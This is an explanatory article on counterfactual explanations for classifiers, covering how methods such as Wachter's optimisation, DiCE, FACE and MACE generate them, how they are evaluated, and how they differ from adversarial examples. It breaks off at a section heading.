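# Counterfactual explanations for classifiers: how they are generated and whether they stay reliable under adversarial conditions

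## What a counterfactual explanation is

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to a classifier's input that would have changed its decision. A classifier is a model that assigns an input, such as a loan application or an X-ray image, to one of several classes, such as "approve" or "refuse". If a bank's classifier refuses an applicant, a counterfactual explanation might be "with 5,000 less debt, you would have got the loan". This explanation does not describe how the model works internally.

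Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) gave counterfactual explanations their standard form in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, which they wrote with the EU's data protection law in mind. Until then, "explanation" had mostly meant conveying an algorithm's internal logic, or an approximation of it, which is extremely hard to do for a layperson when the internal state of a modern network can contain millions of variables. They proposed describing only how the decision depends on external facts. In their example, a lender refuses an applicant with an income of £30,000 but would have accepted the same applicant at £45,000. To choose which altered case to describe, they borrowed the notion of the closest possible world from philosophy. Among all the altered cases that would get the other decision, the closest is the one that differs least from the real case.

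An invented lender will serve as an example. It scores applicants on two features, both in thousands, and approves at 0 or above:

score = 0.1 × income − 0.2 × debt − 2

An applicant with an income of 30 and a debt of 10 scores 3 − 2 − 2 = −1, so the lender refuses. This applicant is the factual input, the case the classifier actually decided. Approval is the target class, which the counterfactual must reach. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the decision switches, here the straight line income = 20 + 2 × debt. The applicant could reach it by earning 10 more, by owing 5 less, or by many combinations of smaller changes to both. A method for finding counterfactuals therefore needs a rule for choosing among them.

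### Finding the nearest change

To train a classifier, a developer adjusts its internal weights until its outputs fit the known answers. Wachter and colleagues turn this around. They freeze the weights and adjust the input, looking for the altered input x′ that solves

min over x′, max over λ: λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where x is the factual input, f(x′) the classifier's score for the altered one, y′ the score wanted and d a distance. The squared term is a penalty for missing the target, and d is a penalty for straying from the real case. The number λ sets the exchange rate between them.

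Most of the substance is in d. Their suggestion is to add up the absolute changes, each divided by the feature's median absolute deviation (MAD):

d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

The MAD of income is the median distance between each person's income and the median income. Dividing a change in a feature by that feature's MAD puts features on a common scale, so a change of 5 counts as small in a feature that varies a lot. A few very high incomes also affect the MAD much less than they would affect the standard deviation.

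If the MADs are 8 for income and 5 for debt, earning 10 more is a distance of 10/8 = 1.25, owing 5 less is a distance of 5/5 = 1.0, and every mixture of the two falls in between. The search therefore reduces the debt, but by how much depends on λ. At λ = 1 the objective is lowest when the applicant repays 2.5, which gives a score of −0.5, still a refusal. At λ = 10 it is lowest when the applicant repays 4.75, which gives a score of −0.05. So Wachter and colleagues solve the problem repeatedly, raising λ until the score is close enough to the target. With neural networks, a search can also settle in a poor local minimum, so they start from several random points and keep the best result.

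Adding up absolute changes tends to leave most features unchanged. If the lender squared each scaled change before adding them up, the nearest point on the boundary would have the applicant earn 3.9 more and owe 3.05 less, because squaring gives two small changes a smaller total than one large one.

An experiment in the same paper shows how much the choice of distance matters. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grade-point average and entrance exam score, then looked for changes that would give each of five students an average prediction. With plain squared distance, and with race restricted to its two permitted values, the counterfactuals changed one student's grade-point average from 3.7 to −1.6 and another's from 2.7 to 8.4. Squared distance treated a one-point change in grade average the same as a one-point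 change in exam score, although the five students' exam scores ranged from 18 to 48. With the MAD distance, none of the five grade averages changed. The exam scores changed instead, as did race for the two Black students.

The MAD has a weakness too, because it makes the explanation depend on the other applicants. If their incomes in the invented lender example had varied more, giving a MAD above 10, the income change would have had a weighted distance below 1.0 and the search would have picked it, even with the same classifier and the same applicant. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) rejects as unjustified the assumption that the distribution of the training data alone can make features comparable. The objection seems right, since a MAD measures how much people differ, which is a poor guide to how hard it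 is for any one of them to change. Wachter and colleagues offered the MAD only as a sensible first choice, to be refined for the task and the person.

### What makes a counterfactual a good one

Researchers broadly agree on which properties a counterfactual should have, but much less on how to measure them. The first is validity, which means that the classifier assigns the altered input to the target class. Over many cases, validity is measured as a rate, which *Fair Recourse for All* (2026) computes as the share of people whose counterfactual gets the favourable decision. Proximity is how close the counterfactual is to the factual input under a stated distance measure. Sparsity means changing few features. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) counts the changed features, while *CEL* (2026), a software library and benchmark for comparing methods,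 reports the fraction of features changed.

A counterfactual is plausible if it looks like a case that could occur in the data. A grade average of −1.6 is clearly implausible. On images, the same minimisation can produce an adversarial example, an input with a change too small for people to notice but large enough to make the classifier err. *CEL* measures plausibility as the likelihood of the counterfactual under a statistical model of the data. *Fair Recourse for All* instead uses the error that an autoencoder, a network trained to rebuild its inputs, makes when rebuilding the counterfactual. The two measures may rank methods differently, so a claim that one method is "more plausible" is hard to interpret without knowing which measure was used.

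Actionability limits the changes to those the person can make. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, sort features more finely than most: race is immutable, a bank balance is actionable, and a credit score is mutable but not actionable, because it can change as a result of other things but people can't set it directly. They also distinguish plausibility from feasibility. The data may well include someone just like the applicant but with a better credit score, which makes that counterfactual plausible but no easier for the applicant to achieve.

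Diversity, finally, means offering several distinct counterfactuals. *ACE* (2025) justifies it as giving the user a choice, and Wachter and colleagues had already argued that a single counterfactual may point to a fact that the person cannot alter while another route lies open. For the invented applicant, a diverse answer would give both the debt and the income. (The word is slippery: *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* uses it for the variety of features changed within one counterfactual.)

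These properties can conflict. *CEL* measures proximity between continuous features by Euclidean (straight-line) distance. When the lender's two features are each divided by their MAD, the distance to the debt-only change is 1.0, and the distance to the mixed change (earn 3.9 more, owe 3.05 less) is about 0.78. The mixed change is therefore closer, but the debt-only change is sparser, and no point on the boundary is best on both measures. This conflict may be mild in practice. *Actionable and diverse counterfactual explanations incorporating domain knowledge and plausibility constraints* (2025) compared eight algorithms on 140 datasets and found that sparse methods tended to do better on proximity too. The trade-off it found was between diversity and plausibility, because there are few realistic ways to vary features that depend strongly on one another.

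In *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, Amgoud and Cooper (2026) state nine desirable properties as axioms and prove that some combinations are logically impossible. For example, no method can meet these three requirements for every classifier and every input: every case gets an explanation, the explanation contains only new feature values, and those values guarantee a different decision whatever the remaining features are. "Debt of 5" works for this applicant's income but fails the third requirement, because an applicant with a debt of 5 and an income of 20 still scores −1. Fixing the values of both features would solve the problem in this example, but not in every case. According to Amgoud and Cooper's classification, nearly all existing methods produce local explanations, which apply only to the case being explained, so it is a mistake to read one as a general rule such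 as "people who owe 5,000 get loans".

### The difference from feature attribution

The other common way to explain a single decision is feature attribution, which scores each feature by its contribution to the outcome. The best-known methods are LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the classifier's behaviour around the case, and SHAP, which uses a rule from game theory to divide credit for the outcome among the features.

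The two approaches can single out different features for the same refusal. Suppose the lender's average applicant has an income of 40 and a debt of 8 (also invented figures), and so scores 0.4. The refused applicant scores 1.4 less. A simple form of attribution multiplies each feature's weight by the applicant's distance from the average, which assigns 1.0 of this gap to income and 0.4 to debt. Income is therefore the main reason for the refusal under attribution, but the nearest counterfactual changes debt. These results are consistent because attribution explains the applicant's gap from the average, while the counterfactual is the smallest change that would reverse the refusal.

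In *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*, Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues (2020) say that attribution methods tend to focus on whether a feature's value is sufficient for a decision, and counterfactuals on whether it is necessary. A value is necessary if changing it alone would change the decision. It is sufficient if keeping it fixed preserves the decision whatever happens to the other features. To test this on three datasets about income and credit, they let a counterfactual generator change only the features that LIME or SHAP had ranked highest, then only the others. The top-ranked features were often neither necessary nor sufficient. On two of the datasets, changing features outside the top three produced more counterfactuals than changing any one of the top three. For a hospital admissions model with over 200 features, the counterfactual method DiCE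 ranked triage data as most important, while LIME ranked the patient's chief complaint highest and SHAP ranked demographics highest.

The test favors counterfactual methods because it uses counterfactual generators to take the measurements, and even those methods disagreed with each other. Feature attributions and counterfactual explanations are also not entirely separate. *On the Connection between Game-Theoretic Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) proves that, under certain conditions on the counterfactuals, SHAP-style attributions equal an importance score based on how often counterfactuals change each feature.

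Attribution can mislead someone who wants a different decision. Wachter and colleagues drew a wavy curve for a score that depends on one variable, then looked for the value of that variable that would lower the score to −10. Using a straight-line approximation of the curve, they got −2.5, where the true score was 91.5. The counterfactual was 2.15. They chose the curve to make this point, and they concede that a counterfactual doesn't help someone who wants to know the local slope.

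### Why these are not causal counterfactuals

In the study of causation, a counterfactual is what would have happened if one thing had been different, including everything that would have changed as a result. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021) note in *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* that the counterfactuals in this field are different. The search changes some features freely and holds the rest constant, even though changing one feature in the world often changes others.

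Wachter and colleagues knew that they were treating features as independent, and defended the choice. Accurate causal models are hard to build and harder to explain to a lay audience. Counterfactuals can also help people find mistakes in their records, and for that purpose the assumption is reasonable, because a clerk who mistypes someone's income does not change their debt.

The assumption that one feature can change while the others stay fixed is less reasonable once somebody acts on the explanation. Barocas and colleagues describe a lender that considers income and length of employment. An applicant who is told to earn more and moves to a better-paid job also resets their length of employment, so they may be refused again.

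The error can also run the other way and ask too much. In an example from Karimi and colleagues, a lender approves if salary plus five times savings reaches $225,000. The applicant has a salary of $75,000 and savings of $25,000, which makes $200,000. The candidate counterfactuals are a salary of $100,000 or savings of $30,000. But suppose people in this world save 30% of their salary. Then the calculation takes three steps:

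1. Work out what is particular to this person: savings of $25,000 are $2,500 more than 30% of the salary.
2. Make the change, here a rise in salary to $85,000.
3. Let the consequences follow: savings become $25,500 + $2,500 = $28,000.

A rise of $10,000 is enough, because it brings the total to exactly $225,000. This change is about half the size of the one in the nearest counterfactual, when each is measured against the feature's range. The advice to the invented applicant would change in the same way. If 30% of any extra income went to paying off debt, earning 6.25 more would reach the boundary with a change of size 0.78, compared with 1.0 for repaying 5 directly.

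Karimi and colleagues therefore propose searching for the set of actions, or interventions, that requires the least effort and whose consequences include the favourable decision. They prove that making the changes in a nearest counterfactual guarantees that decision, in general, only if the changed features have no effect on any others. On a German credit dataset, they compared the two approaches for 50 people classified as risky. The actions taken from nearest counterfactuals required on average 39% more effort with one type of classifier and 65% more with another. For one 32-year-old man, the nearest counterfactual amounted to waiting six years. The intervention requiring the least effort was to wait one year and borrow $800 less, which would also shorten the loan.

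Those savings depend on how accurate the causal model is, and here the researchers specified the causal graph themselves and estimated its equations by linear regression. They acknowledge that the true model is rarely known, a problem that a follow-up by Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues, *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge*, also takes as its starting point. The researchers also suggested calling these explanations "contrastive" instead of "counterfactual", but the term has not caught on.

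### Who uses them

The most studied use of counterfactual explanations is recourse, which means telling a person what they would have to change to obtain the favourable decision. The causal objection is also strongest for this use.

An operator, someone who works with a classifier's outputs and may accept or override them, can use a counterfactual as a check. Suppose a loan officer reads that the classifier would have approved an applicant with 5,000 less debt. If the officer knows that the applicant repaid 6,000 last week, they have good reason to doubt the refusal. For this, the officer needs only a correct account of what the classifier would have done with the right figure, not a causal model.

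Developers use counterfactuals for debugging. In the law school experiment, the counterfactuals for Black students included a change of race, which was direct evidence that the network's predictions depended on race. The counterfactuals for white students did not change race, but Wachter and colleagues warn against concluding from such a result that race played no part. Debugging also requires different search settings from recourse. Applicants can't act on advice to change their race, so a recourse tool will exclude race from the features the search can change. With that restriction, the developer would not have seen the problem.

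## How counterfactuals are found in tables of data

The invented lender has two features and a straight boundary, so a person can find the nearest approved case by hand. A real credit model may use dozens of features, some of them categories such as occupation, and nobody can draw its boundary, so finding a counterfactual requires a search. Search methods differ mainly in how much access to the classifier they need and in what they guarantee about the result.

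### Gradient descent and its local minima

The method of Wachter and colleagues needs a classifier whose gradient a program can compute. The gradient gives the rate at which the objective rises or falls as each feature changes. The program starts from the factual input or a random point and moves every feature a small step in the direction that lowers the objective. It recomputes the gradient and repeats until the objective stops falling, then returns a single altered case. Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues note in *Counterfactual Training* (2026) that most later methods still use this procedure, called gradient descent, and differ in what they add to the objective. Gradient descent does not work on a decision tree, because a tree's score changes in jumps and is flat everywhere else.

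Even with a smooth classifier, the search can end at the wrong point. Suppose the lender now uses a neural network, and an applicant has asked for a 24-month loan. The points below show how the network's score varies with the loan term, with straight lines between them. The lender still approves scores of 0 or above. The objective is 100 × score² plus the number of months changed.

| Loan term (months) | Score | Objective |
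|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 4 |
| 22 | −1.2 | 146 |
| 24 (requested) | −1.0 | 100 |
| 34 | 0 | 10 |

At 24 months the score improves as the term gets longer, so gradient descent lengthens the loan. It stops at 33.5 months, where the objective is 9.75, and a larger λ would take it closer to 34. Shortening the loan by 4 months would also have secured approval, with less than half the change. But the objective rises between 24 and 22 months, and gradient descent only moves downhill. The applicant would be told "with a 34-month loan, you would have been approved", which is true but not the nearest counterfactual. Raising λ doesn't help, because it also raises the hump at 22 months.

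Wachter and colleagues' random starting points help only some of the time. In this example, a start between 20 and 22 months leads to the shorter loan, and one between 22 and 34 to the longer loan. If the program draws starting points uniformly from the whole range, one in seven finds the smaller change, and ten starts would all miss it about one time in five. With dozens of features, nobody knows how many such valleys there are or how many starts would be enough.

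### DiCE: several counterfactuals at once

Restarting the search can also produce several different counterfactuals, but only by luck. DiCE, which Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019) introduced in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, searches for a set of k counterfactuals together and rewards them for being different:

min over c₁, …, cₖ: (1/k) Σᵢ yloss(f(cᵢ), y) + (λ₁/k) Σᵢ dist(cᵢ, x) − λ₂ · det(K)

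where Kᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + dist(cᵢ, cⱼ))

The first two terms are the same kinds of penalty as in the objective of Wachter and colleagues, averaged over the set of counterfactuals, with y as the target class. The third term is the determinant of a matrix of similarities between the counterfactuals. For two counterfactuals with similarity s, it equals 1 − s², which is 0 when they are identical and approaches 1 as they move apart.

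For the lender with two features, one possible pair contains the debt repayment twice, and another contains the debt repayment and the income rise. DiCE averages the MAD-scaled changes over the features, so the repayment is at a distance of 0.5, the income rise is at 0.625, and the two are 1.125 apart. Their similarity is 0.47, which gives the mixed pair a determinant of 0.78. With the weights that Mothilal and colleagues chose, λ₁ = 0.5 and λ₂ = 1, the mixed pair's distance term is 0.03 higher than the repeated pair's and its diversity term is 0.78 higher, so DiCE selects the mixed pair.

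DiCE penalizes a counterfactual for missing the target class with a hinge loss, max(0, 1 − z · logit), where the logit is the classifier's raw output and z is +1 or −1 depending on the class wanted. The loss falls to zero once the counterfactual is safely across the decision boundary. A penalty that kept pushing the predicted probability towards 1 would lead to larger changes for the applicant than the decision requires. DiCE represents a categorical feature such as occupation as a list of numbers between 0 and 1, one for each occupation, and picks the occupation with the largest number at the end. A last pass then returns continuous features that changed only slightly to their original values, as long as the decision holds.

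Mothilal and colleagues tested DiCE on 500 cases from each of four datasets and asked for up to ten counterfactuals per case. Nearly all were valid and distinct. On COMPAS, a dataset of bail decisions, random restarts of the single-counterfactual method produced sets of ten in which most counterfactuals were duplicates or invalid. DiCE's counterfactuals were further from the factual input because they also had to differ from one another. Slack and colleagues place DiCE in the same "hill-climbing" family as the method of Wachter and colleagues, so it can also stop in a local minimum.

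### Sampling outwards

The growing-spheres method needs only the classifier's decisions, so it can be used by an outsider who can submit applications and read the results but has no access to gradients. It draws random points from a small ball around the factual input and runs the classifier on each. If none reaches the target class, it draws from a ring just outside the ball, then from wider rings, until a point does. A final pass restores as many features as possible to their original values while keeping the point in the target class.

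This search works well with few features. For the invented lender, with each feature divided by its MAD, the straight-line distance to the boundary is 0.78, and about one in five points on a circle of radius 1.0 is an approval. If the lender used 20 features and a flat boundary were equally far away, only about one in 70,000 points at that radius would be an approval. The search would then either require a huge number of queries or keep widening the ring and return a change much larger than necessary.

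### Using real cases

The simplest method searches the existing data for the closest case that the classifier assigns to the target class. It works with any classifier and always succeeds if the data contain such a case. The counterfactual is realistic because it describes a real person, but showing it to another customer may violate that person's privacy.

FACE provides a path to the counterfactual as well as the counterfactual itself. It links each case in the data to similar ones, either all those within a set distance or a fixed number of nearest neighbours, and then searches this network for a path from the applicant to a case in the target class. It also requires the cases to lie where the data are dense enough. The applicant therefore sees a series of small steps between real people's cases, none of which passes through a combination of features that hardly anyone has.

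Neither method can return a case that is missing from the data. An applicant who differs from an approved person in eight features may need to change only two of them, but if nobody in the data matches the applicant with just those two changes, the explanation will list all eight. *Generating Likely Counterfactuals Using Sum-Product Networks* (Němeček, Pevný and Mareček, 2024) reports that, in experiments on the Give Me Some Credit dataset, FACE changed 8.4 features on average, while an exact search changed 2.1.

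### Proving that nothing is closer

Exact search treats the classifier as a set of equations or logical rules, so a solver can analyze it without trying points one by one. Karimi, Barthe and colleagues (2019) took this approach in *Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Consequential Decisions*. Their method, MACE, translates the classifier into a logical formula, adds the condition that the distance is at most δ, and runs a solver that either finds an input that meets all the conditions or proves that none exists. It then adjusts δ by halving the remaining range.

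For the 24-month loan, if the term must be a whole number of months and the search begins with a range of 16, the steps are:

1. Is there an approved term within 8 months of 24? Yes.
2. Within 4 months? Yes, 20 months.
3. Within 2 months? No.
4. Within 3 months? No.

A change of 4 months is therefore provably the smallest. The hump that stopped gradient descent does not affect the solver, because the solver does not move along the curve. For continuous features, MACE stops when the gap between the last "yes" and the last "no" is below a chosen tolerance. A tolerance of one thousandth of the maximum distance requires ten solver calls.

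Karimi and colleagues compared MACE with three other methods on 500 cases from each of three datasets. On average, MACE's counterfactuals were 70% closer to the original cases on Adult, a census dataset for predicting income, 75% closer on a credit dataset and 21% closer on COMPAS. With a logistic regression as the classifier and distance measured by the sum of scaled changes, they were 92% closer than the nearest real case on Adult but only 8% closer on COMPAS. COMPAS has few features, which probably makes it easier to find a close match in the data.

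Karimi and colleagues call MACE model-agnostic because it handles decision trees, random forests, logistic regression and neural networks. But it needs the classifier's complete specification, which usually only the owner has, and its running time depends on the solver. The neural network in their experiments was tiny, with two hidden layers of ten neurons each. Integer programming, which Němeček and colleagues use, also scales poorly. They gave their solver two minutes per case and took the best solutions it had found. If the solver runs out of time, its best solution may still be valid, but it hasn't proved that no closer one exists.

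### Keeping the counterfactual plausible

A provably nearest counterfactual can still be a case that never occurs, so many methods also account for plausibility in the search. One approach uses a prototype, which is a typical case of the target class. The objective includes the distance from the counterfactual to the prototype, which steers the search towards typical approved applicants.

Another approach estimates how common each combination of features is. FACE uses a kernel density estimate, which places a small bump of probability on every data point and adds the bumps up, but this estimate works poorly with categorical features. LiCE, a method by Němeček and colleagues, uses a sum-product network, which builds the joint distribution by adding and multiplying simple distributions of single features. LiCE can either reward higher likelihood in the objective or require every counterfactual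 to meet a minimum likelihood.

Requiring a minimum likelihood can force larger changes and make counterfactuals harder to find. On Give Me Some Credit, exact search without the minimum changed 2.1 features at a distance of 5.9. When Němeček and colleagues required a likelihood at least equal to the median of the training data, LiCE changed 4.4 features at a distance of 11.0 and found an answer within the time limit for only 60% of cases. Its counterfactuals were far more plausible by their measure. Whether the added plausibility justifies twice the change probably depends on whether the applicant has to act on the counterfactual.

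Some methods use a learned generative model to steer the search toward plausible counterfactuals. REVISE and C-CHVAE train a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each case into a short code and can turn new codes into realistic cases. REVISE runs gradient descent on the code, and C-CHVAE runs growing spheres on it. Both then decode the result into a table row. These methods assume that the decoder produces only realistic cases, but whether it does depends on how well it has learned the data.

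More recent methods train a network to produce counterfactuals directly, so each new case needs little or no search. Sabu, Vidhya S and Krishnan (2026), in *PAR*, report median times of 0.1 to 0.2 seconds per counterfactual for such a generator, compared with 18 to 145 seconds for DiCE. But the generator has to be trained in advance, and PAR needs a new one for each different set of features that people cannot change.

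### Fixing age and other features

Most of these methods can hold a feature fixed. A gradient search leaves that feature out of the updates. MACE adds a condition to its formula, such as "age equals the applicant's age" to keep age fixed, or "age is at least the applicant's age" to allow it only to increase. A search through real cases can discard any that differ on the fixed features. Limits on a feature's range work the same way, and would have ruled out the law student's grade average of −1.6.

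A bank that doesn't constrain age when it generates counterfactuals will understate how much its customers have to do. When Karimi and colleagues explained a random forest trained on the Adult dataset, measuring distance by the sum of scaled changes, the nearest counterfactual changed the person's age in 20% of cases. Many of these counterfactuals made the person younger. In the cases where age had changed, holding it fixed doubled the distance on average. With distance measured by the largest single change, 84% of the nearest counterfactuals changed age.

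Altmeyer and colleagues point out that waiting many years for a better decision is hardly feasible, so it may make sense to treat age as immutable rather than let it increase. Constraints on single features also don't prevent impossible combinations, such as a new degree at a younger age. DiCE filters these out after the search using causal rules that someone has to supply, while LiCE can include simple rules of this kind in the search itself.

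Most of a method's counterfactuals can be valid even when few respect the constraints. In the experiments of Němeček and colleagues on German credit data, 99% of DiCE's counterfactuals were valid, but only 3% also respected the limits on what applicants could change. For exact search, both figures were 99%. DiCE lets users fix features and set ranges, so DiCE's low figure may have more to do with the settings than the method.

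### The methods side by side

The times below for DiCE, FACE and LiCE come from Sabu and colleagues and are ranges of median seconds per counterfactual over three datasets. The times for gradient descent and C-CHVAE come from the *CEL* benchmark, which used different datasets and classifiers, so only large differences between the two sources mean much.

| Method | Access needed | Classifiers covered | Guarantee | Speed |
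|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | Gradients | Differentiable ones | None | Under 1 s |
| DiCE | Gradients | Differentiable ones | None | 18–145 s |
| Growing spheres | Decisions only | Any | None on distance | Depends on number of queries; 12 s for C-CHVAE |
| Nearest real case | Decisions and a dataset | Any | Closest case in the dataset | One pass through the data |
| FACE | Decisions and a dataset | Any | Result is a real case | 5–9 s |
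| Exact search | Full specification | Those a solver can represent, such as trees and small neural networks | Nothing closer, within a tolerance, if the solver finishes | 3–123 s for LiCE |

### A benchmark from 2026

In *FlowCF*, Panagiotou and Ntoutsi (2026) compared seven methods on six datasets: Adult, Bank Marketing, Credit Default, Lending Club, MAGIC (gamma-ray detection) and HTRU2 (pulsar detection). The last two have only numerical features. They trained one neural network per dataset and used every method to explain the same 1,000 unfavourable decisions. The results below are averages over the datasets. Distance is the average change per numerical feature, in standard deviations.

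| Method | Valid (%) | Categorical features changed (%) | Numerical features changed (%) | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent (Wachter) | 86.3 | – | 100.0 | 1.113 |
| DiCE | 100.0 | 14.5 | 89.3 | 0.957 |
| REVISE | 71.7 | 17.2 | 99.0 | 0.819 |
| C-CHVAE | 90.0 | 19.6 | 100.0 | 0.763 |
| TABCF | 92.6 | 45.8 | 89.8 | 1.164 |
| DiCoFlex | 100.0 | 41.1 | 95.3 | 0.824 |
| FlowCF | 93.9 | 39.4 | 28.7 | 0.226 |

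DiCE and DiCoFlex, a generator that proposes many candidates at once, tie for the highest validity. DiCE changes the fewest categorical features. FlowCF, the new method, changes clearly fewer numerical features than the others, and by clearly smaller amounts. It learns a shift from refused cases to approved ones, and a second network then removes the parts of the shift that aren't needed to change the decision.

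FlowCF's lead needs qualifying because the distances cover only valid counterfactuals, and FlowCF failed to produce one in 16% of cases in Credit Default and 11% in Bank Marketing. It doesn't run the classifier when it generates an explanation, so it can't detect these failures, though a user could by querying the classifier once. Panagiotou and Ntoutsi also did not measure plausibility.

The result for gradient descent is surprising because penalising the sum of absolute changes should, at the exact minimum, leave most features unchanged. Panagiotou and Ntoutsi point out that in practice such a penalty does not leave a feature exactly unchanged, and their measure counts any difference, however small, as a change. The version they tested also alters only numerical features, so changes to those features alone must change the classifier's prediction. This may be why the method came second to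 last on distance, even though it was designed to minimise it.

*CEL*, a benchmark of 14 methods on 18 datasets, reports different results. It lists gradient descent among the methods that produce closer counterfactuals, though possibly in regions with little data. C-CHVAE and PPCEF, which uses a learned density model, combined near-perfect validity with high plausibility, and DiCE changed the fewest features. No method was best on every measure. Two of the benchmark's developers also worked on PPCEF, and researchers in this field commonly test their own methods against others.

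Even validity, which should be the easiest property to agree on, varies enormously between studies. C-CHVAE has a near-perfect rate in *CEL*, but only 13% on Adult in the experiments of Němeček and colleagues. For the nearest-neighbour version of FACE on Give Me Some Credit, Němeček and colleagues report 99%, while Sabu and colleagues report 9%. On German credit data the order is reversed, at 28% and 100% respectively. Sabu and colleagues used the same data splits but explained only refusals, whereas Němeček and colleagues drew cases from both classes. This probably explains part of the difference, because finding a route from refusal to approval can be much harder or easier than finding one in the other direction. The figures for refusals are the relevant ones for recourse.

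## How counterfactuals differ from adversarial examples

A program can search for a counterfactual to an image by treating the pixels as features, as it would the columns of a table. But with an ordinary image classifier, the search usually returns an adversarial example, which is useless as an explanation because the viewer can't see what changed.

### The same search

Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, describes the search for counterfactuals and the search for adversarial examples as the same optimisation problem, which Wachter and colleagues set out for counterfactuals. Wachter and colleagues also noticed the overlap and called an adversarial example "a counterfactual by a different name". Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, say that researchers had been using an equivalent computation to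 attack neural networks since 2014, three years before anyone proposed it as a way to explain them.

An attacker usually wants to hide the change to an input, while an explainer wants to point it out. But the same altered input could serve either purpose, so the input alone doesn't show the aim behind it.

### Why images are the hard case

A change too small to see can reverse a classifier's decision. Suppose a classifier classifies photographs of 224 × 224 pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value between 0 and 1, which makes 150,528 values in total. It multiplies each value by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01 and adds up the results. An ordinary image file stores each value as one of 256 levels of brightness, so the smallest possible change to a value is 1/255.

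Now raise every value with a positive weight by one level and lower every value with a negative weight by one level. The score rises by

150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 5.9

If the score is a logit, a photograph with a score of −3 has a 5% probability of belonging to the target class. A change nobody can see raises the score to 2.9 and the probability to 95%. Random noise of the same size would typically move the score by only about 0.015, because its positive and negative effects would mostly cancel out.

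The lender's classifier is linear too, but it has only two features. If incomes run from 0 to 100 and debts from 0 to 50, changing each by 1/255 of its range in the applicant's favor raises the score by 0.08, while the refused applicant needs an increase of 1 to be approved.

Changing the distance measure doesn't solve the problem. To raise the photograph's score by 3, the search could move 300 values from one extreme to the other, or move about half of all the values by one level each. The absolute changes add up to 300 for both options, so the measure that kept the lender's explanation sparse doesn't separate them. The squared changes add up to 300 for the first option and about 1.2 for the second, so minimising squared distance strongly favours the second, invisible change. Freiesleben doubts that any better measure would help. Adversarial images look almost identical to the originals,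 so a distance that matched human perception would also count them as close, and the search would still find them.

Real image classifiers are not linear, and researchers disagree about how far the linear example explains their behaviour. According to Freiesleben, Goodfellow and colleagues attributed adversarial examples to the largely linear behaviour of neural networks, while Tanay and Griffin argued that linearity is neither necessary nor sufficient for them. Ilyas and colleagues proposed that classifiers learn patterns that predict the class but that people don't use. If they are right, an adversarial example may accurately show what the classifier relies on, even though no human can interpret it.

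### Misclassification as the dividing line

Freiesleben argues that an adversarial example must be misclassified, but a counterfactual need not be. He imagines a classifier that assigns the correct class to every image that has one. A search can still find a counterfactual, the nearest image in another class, for instance by altering a handwritten 3 until it is a 9. Nobody can fool this classifier, so it has no adversarial examples, and the two can't be the same thing.

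*Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks* (Goldwasser and Hooker, 2025) gives a similar case from a real network, which had classified a handwritten 6 as a 0 with a probability of 82%. Goldwasser and Hooker altered the image, mainly by lengthening the stroke at the top left, until the network classified it as a 6 with a probability of 70%. The altered image is a counterfactual that the network classifies correctly, so it is the opposite of an adversarial example as Freiesleben defines the term.

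He also explains why the same search so often produces misclassified inputs when applied to images. The training images cover only a tiny part of the space of possible images, and real images of different classes lie far apart. An input close to a photograph but assigned a different class is therefore probably one the classifier never learned to handle. Tabular data has fewer features with simpler dependencies, and classifiers for it tend to extrapolate better.

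This criterion is hard to apply because someone has to know the correct class. People can say whether an image shows a 3 or a 9. For the refused applicant with a debt of 5 instead of 10, the correct decision presumably depends on whether this person would have repaid the loan, which nobody can observe. Browne and Swift go further, arguing that a loan decision has no independent truth because the classifier's output determines what happens. Freiesleben acknowledges that true labels are often expensive or unknown. He suggests looking instead for changes to causally irrelevant features, as when an applicant gets a loan by claiming to own two more pets than they do. This works well in the pet example, but it requires causal knowledge that is rarely available for tabular data and may not even make sense for pixels.

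Freiesleben's second, lesser distinction is that a counterfactual has to be the closest input with a different decision, while an adversarial example only has to be close enough for the attacker's purposes. He argues that an input further away may include changes that made no difference, such as a change of gender, which the applicant would then mistake for a cause. His reasoning is sound, but the definition is stricter than common usage. It would exclude much of what existing methods return, including the 34-month loan that gradient descent found for the applicant who could also have asked for 20 months.

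### Visible and meaningful changes

Most work on images distinguishes the two by whether people can see the change. In *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering*, Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2025) require a visual counterfactual to make a minimal change that is still perceptible and semantically meaningful. They note that attacks on undefended classifiers often produce imperceptible noise instead.

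A visible change is not enough to make an altered image a counterfactual explanation. Browne and Swift cite experiments by Su and colleagues in which changing a single pixel per image was enough to make a network misclassify most images. The change is sparse and anyone can find it, yet it explains nothing. The distinction therefore depends mostly on whether the change is "meaningful", which a person has to judge.

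Browne and Swift say the difference lies in what the inputs mean. The applicant already understands "income" and "debt", so a change in either can be put into words, while a change in pixel 80,412 can't. They conclude that image counterfactuals will not explain anything until researchers can interpret the concepts inside the network. This seems too strong. The handwritten 6 became more recognisable without anyone interpreting the network's inner layers, and the pet example shows that an attacker can also exploit a feature with a clear meaning.

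In their 2026 paper on counterfactual training, Altmeyer and colleagues distinguish adversarial examples from counterfactuals by the size of the change, explicitly departing from Freiesleben. They treat an altered input as an adversarial example if no single feature has changed by more than a small limit ε. A program can check this without true labels or human judges, which suits their purpose because they need thousands of adversarial examples during training.

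Defining adversarial examples in general by how small the change is would give odd results. An applicant with an income of 39.9 and a debt of 10 scores −0.01 with the invented lender and would be approved with an income of 40. Few people would call that tiny change an attack, because anyone who falls just short of a threshold could cross it with a similar one.

### Staying close to real data

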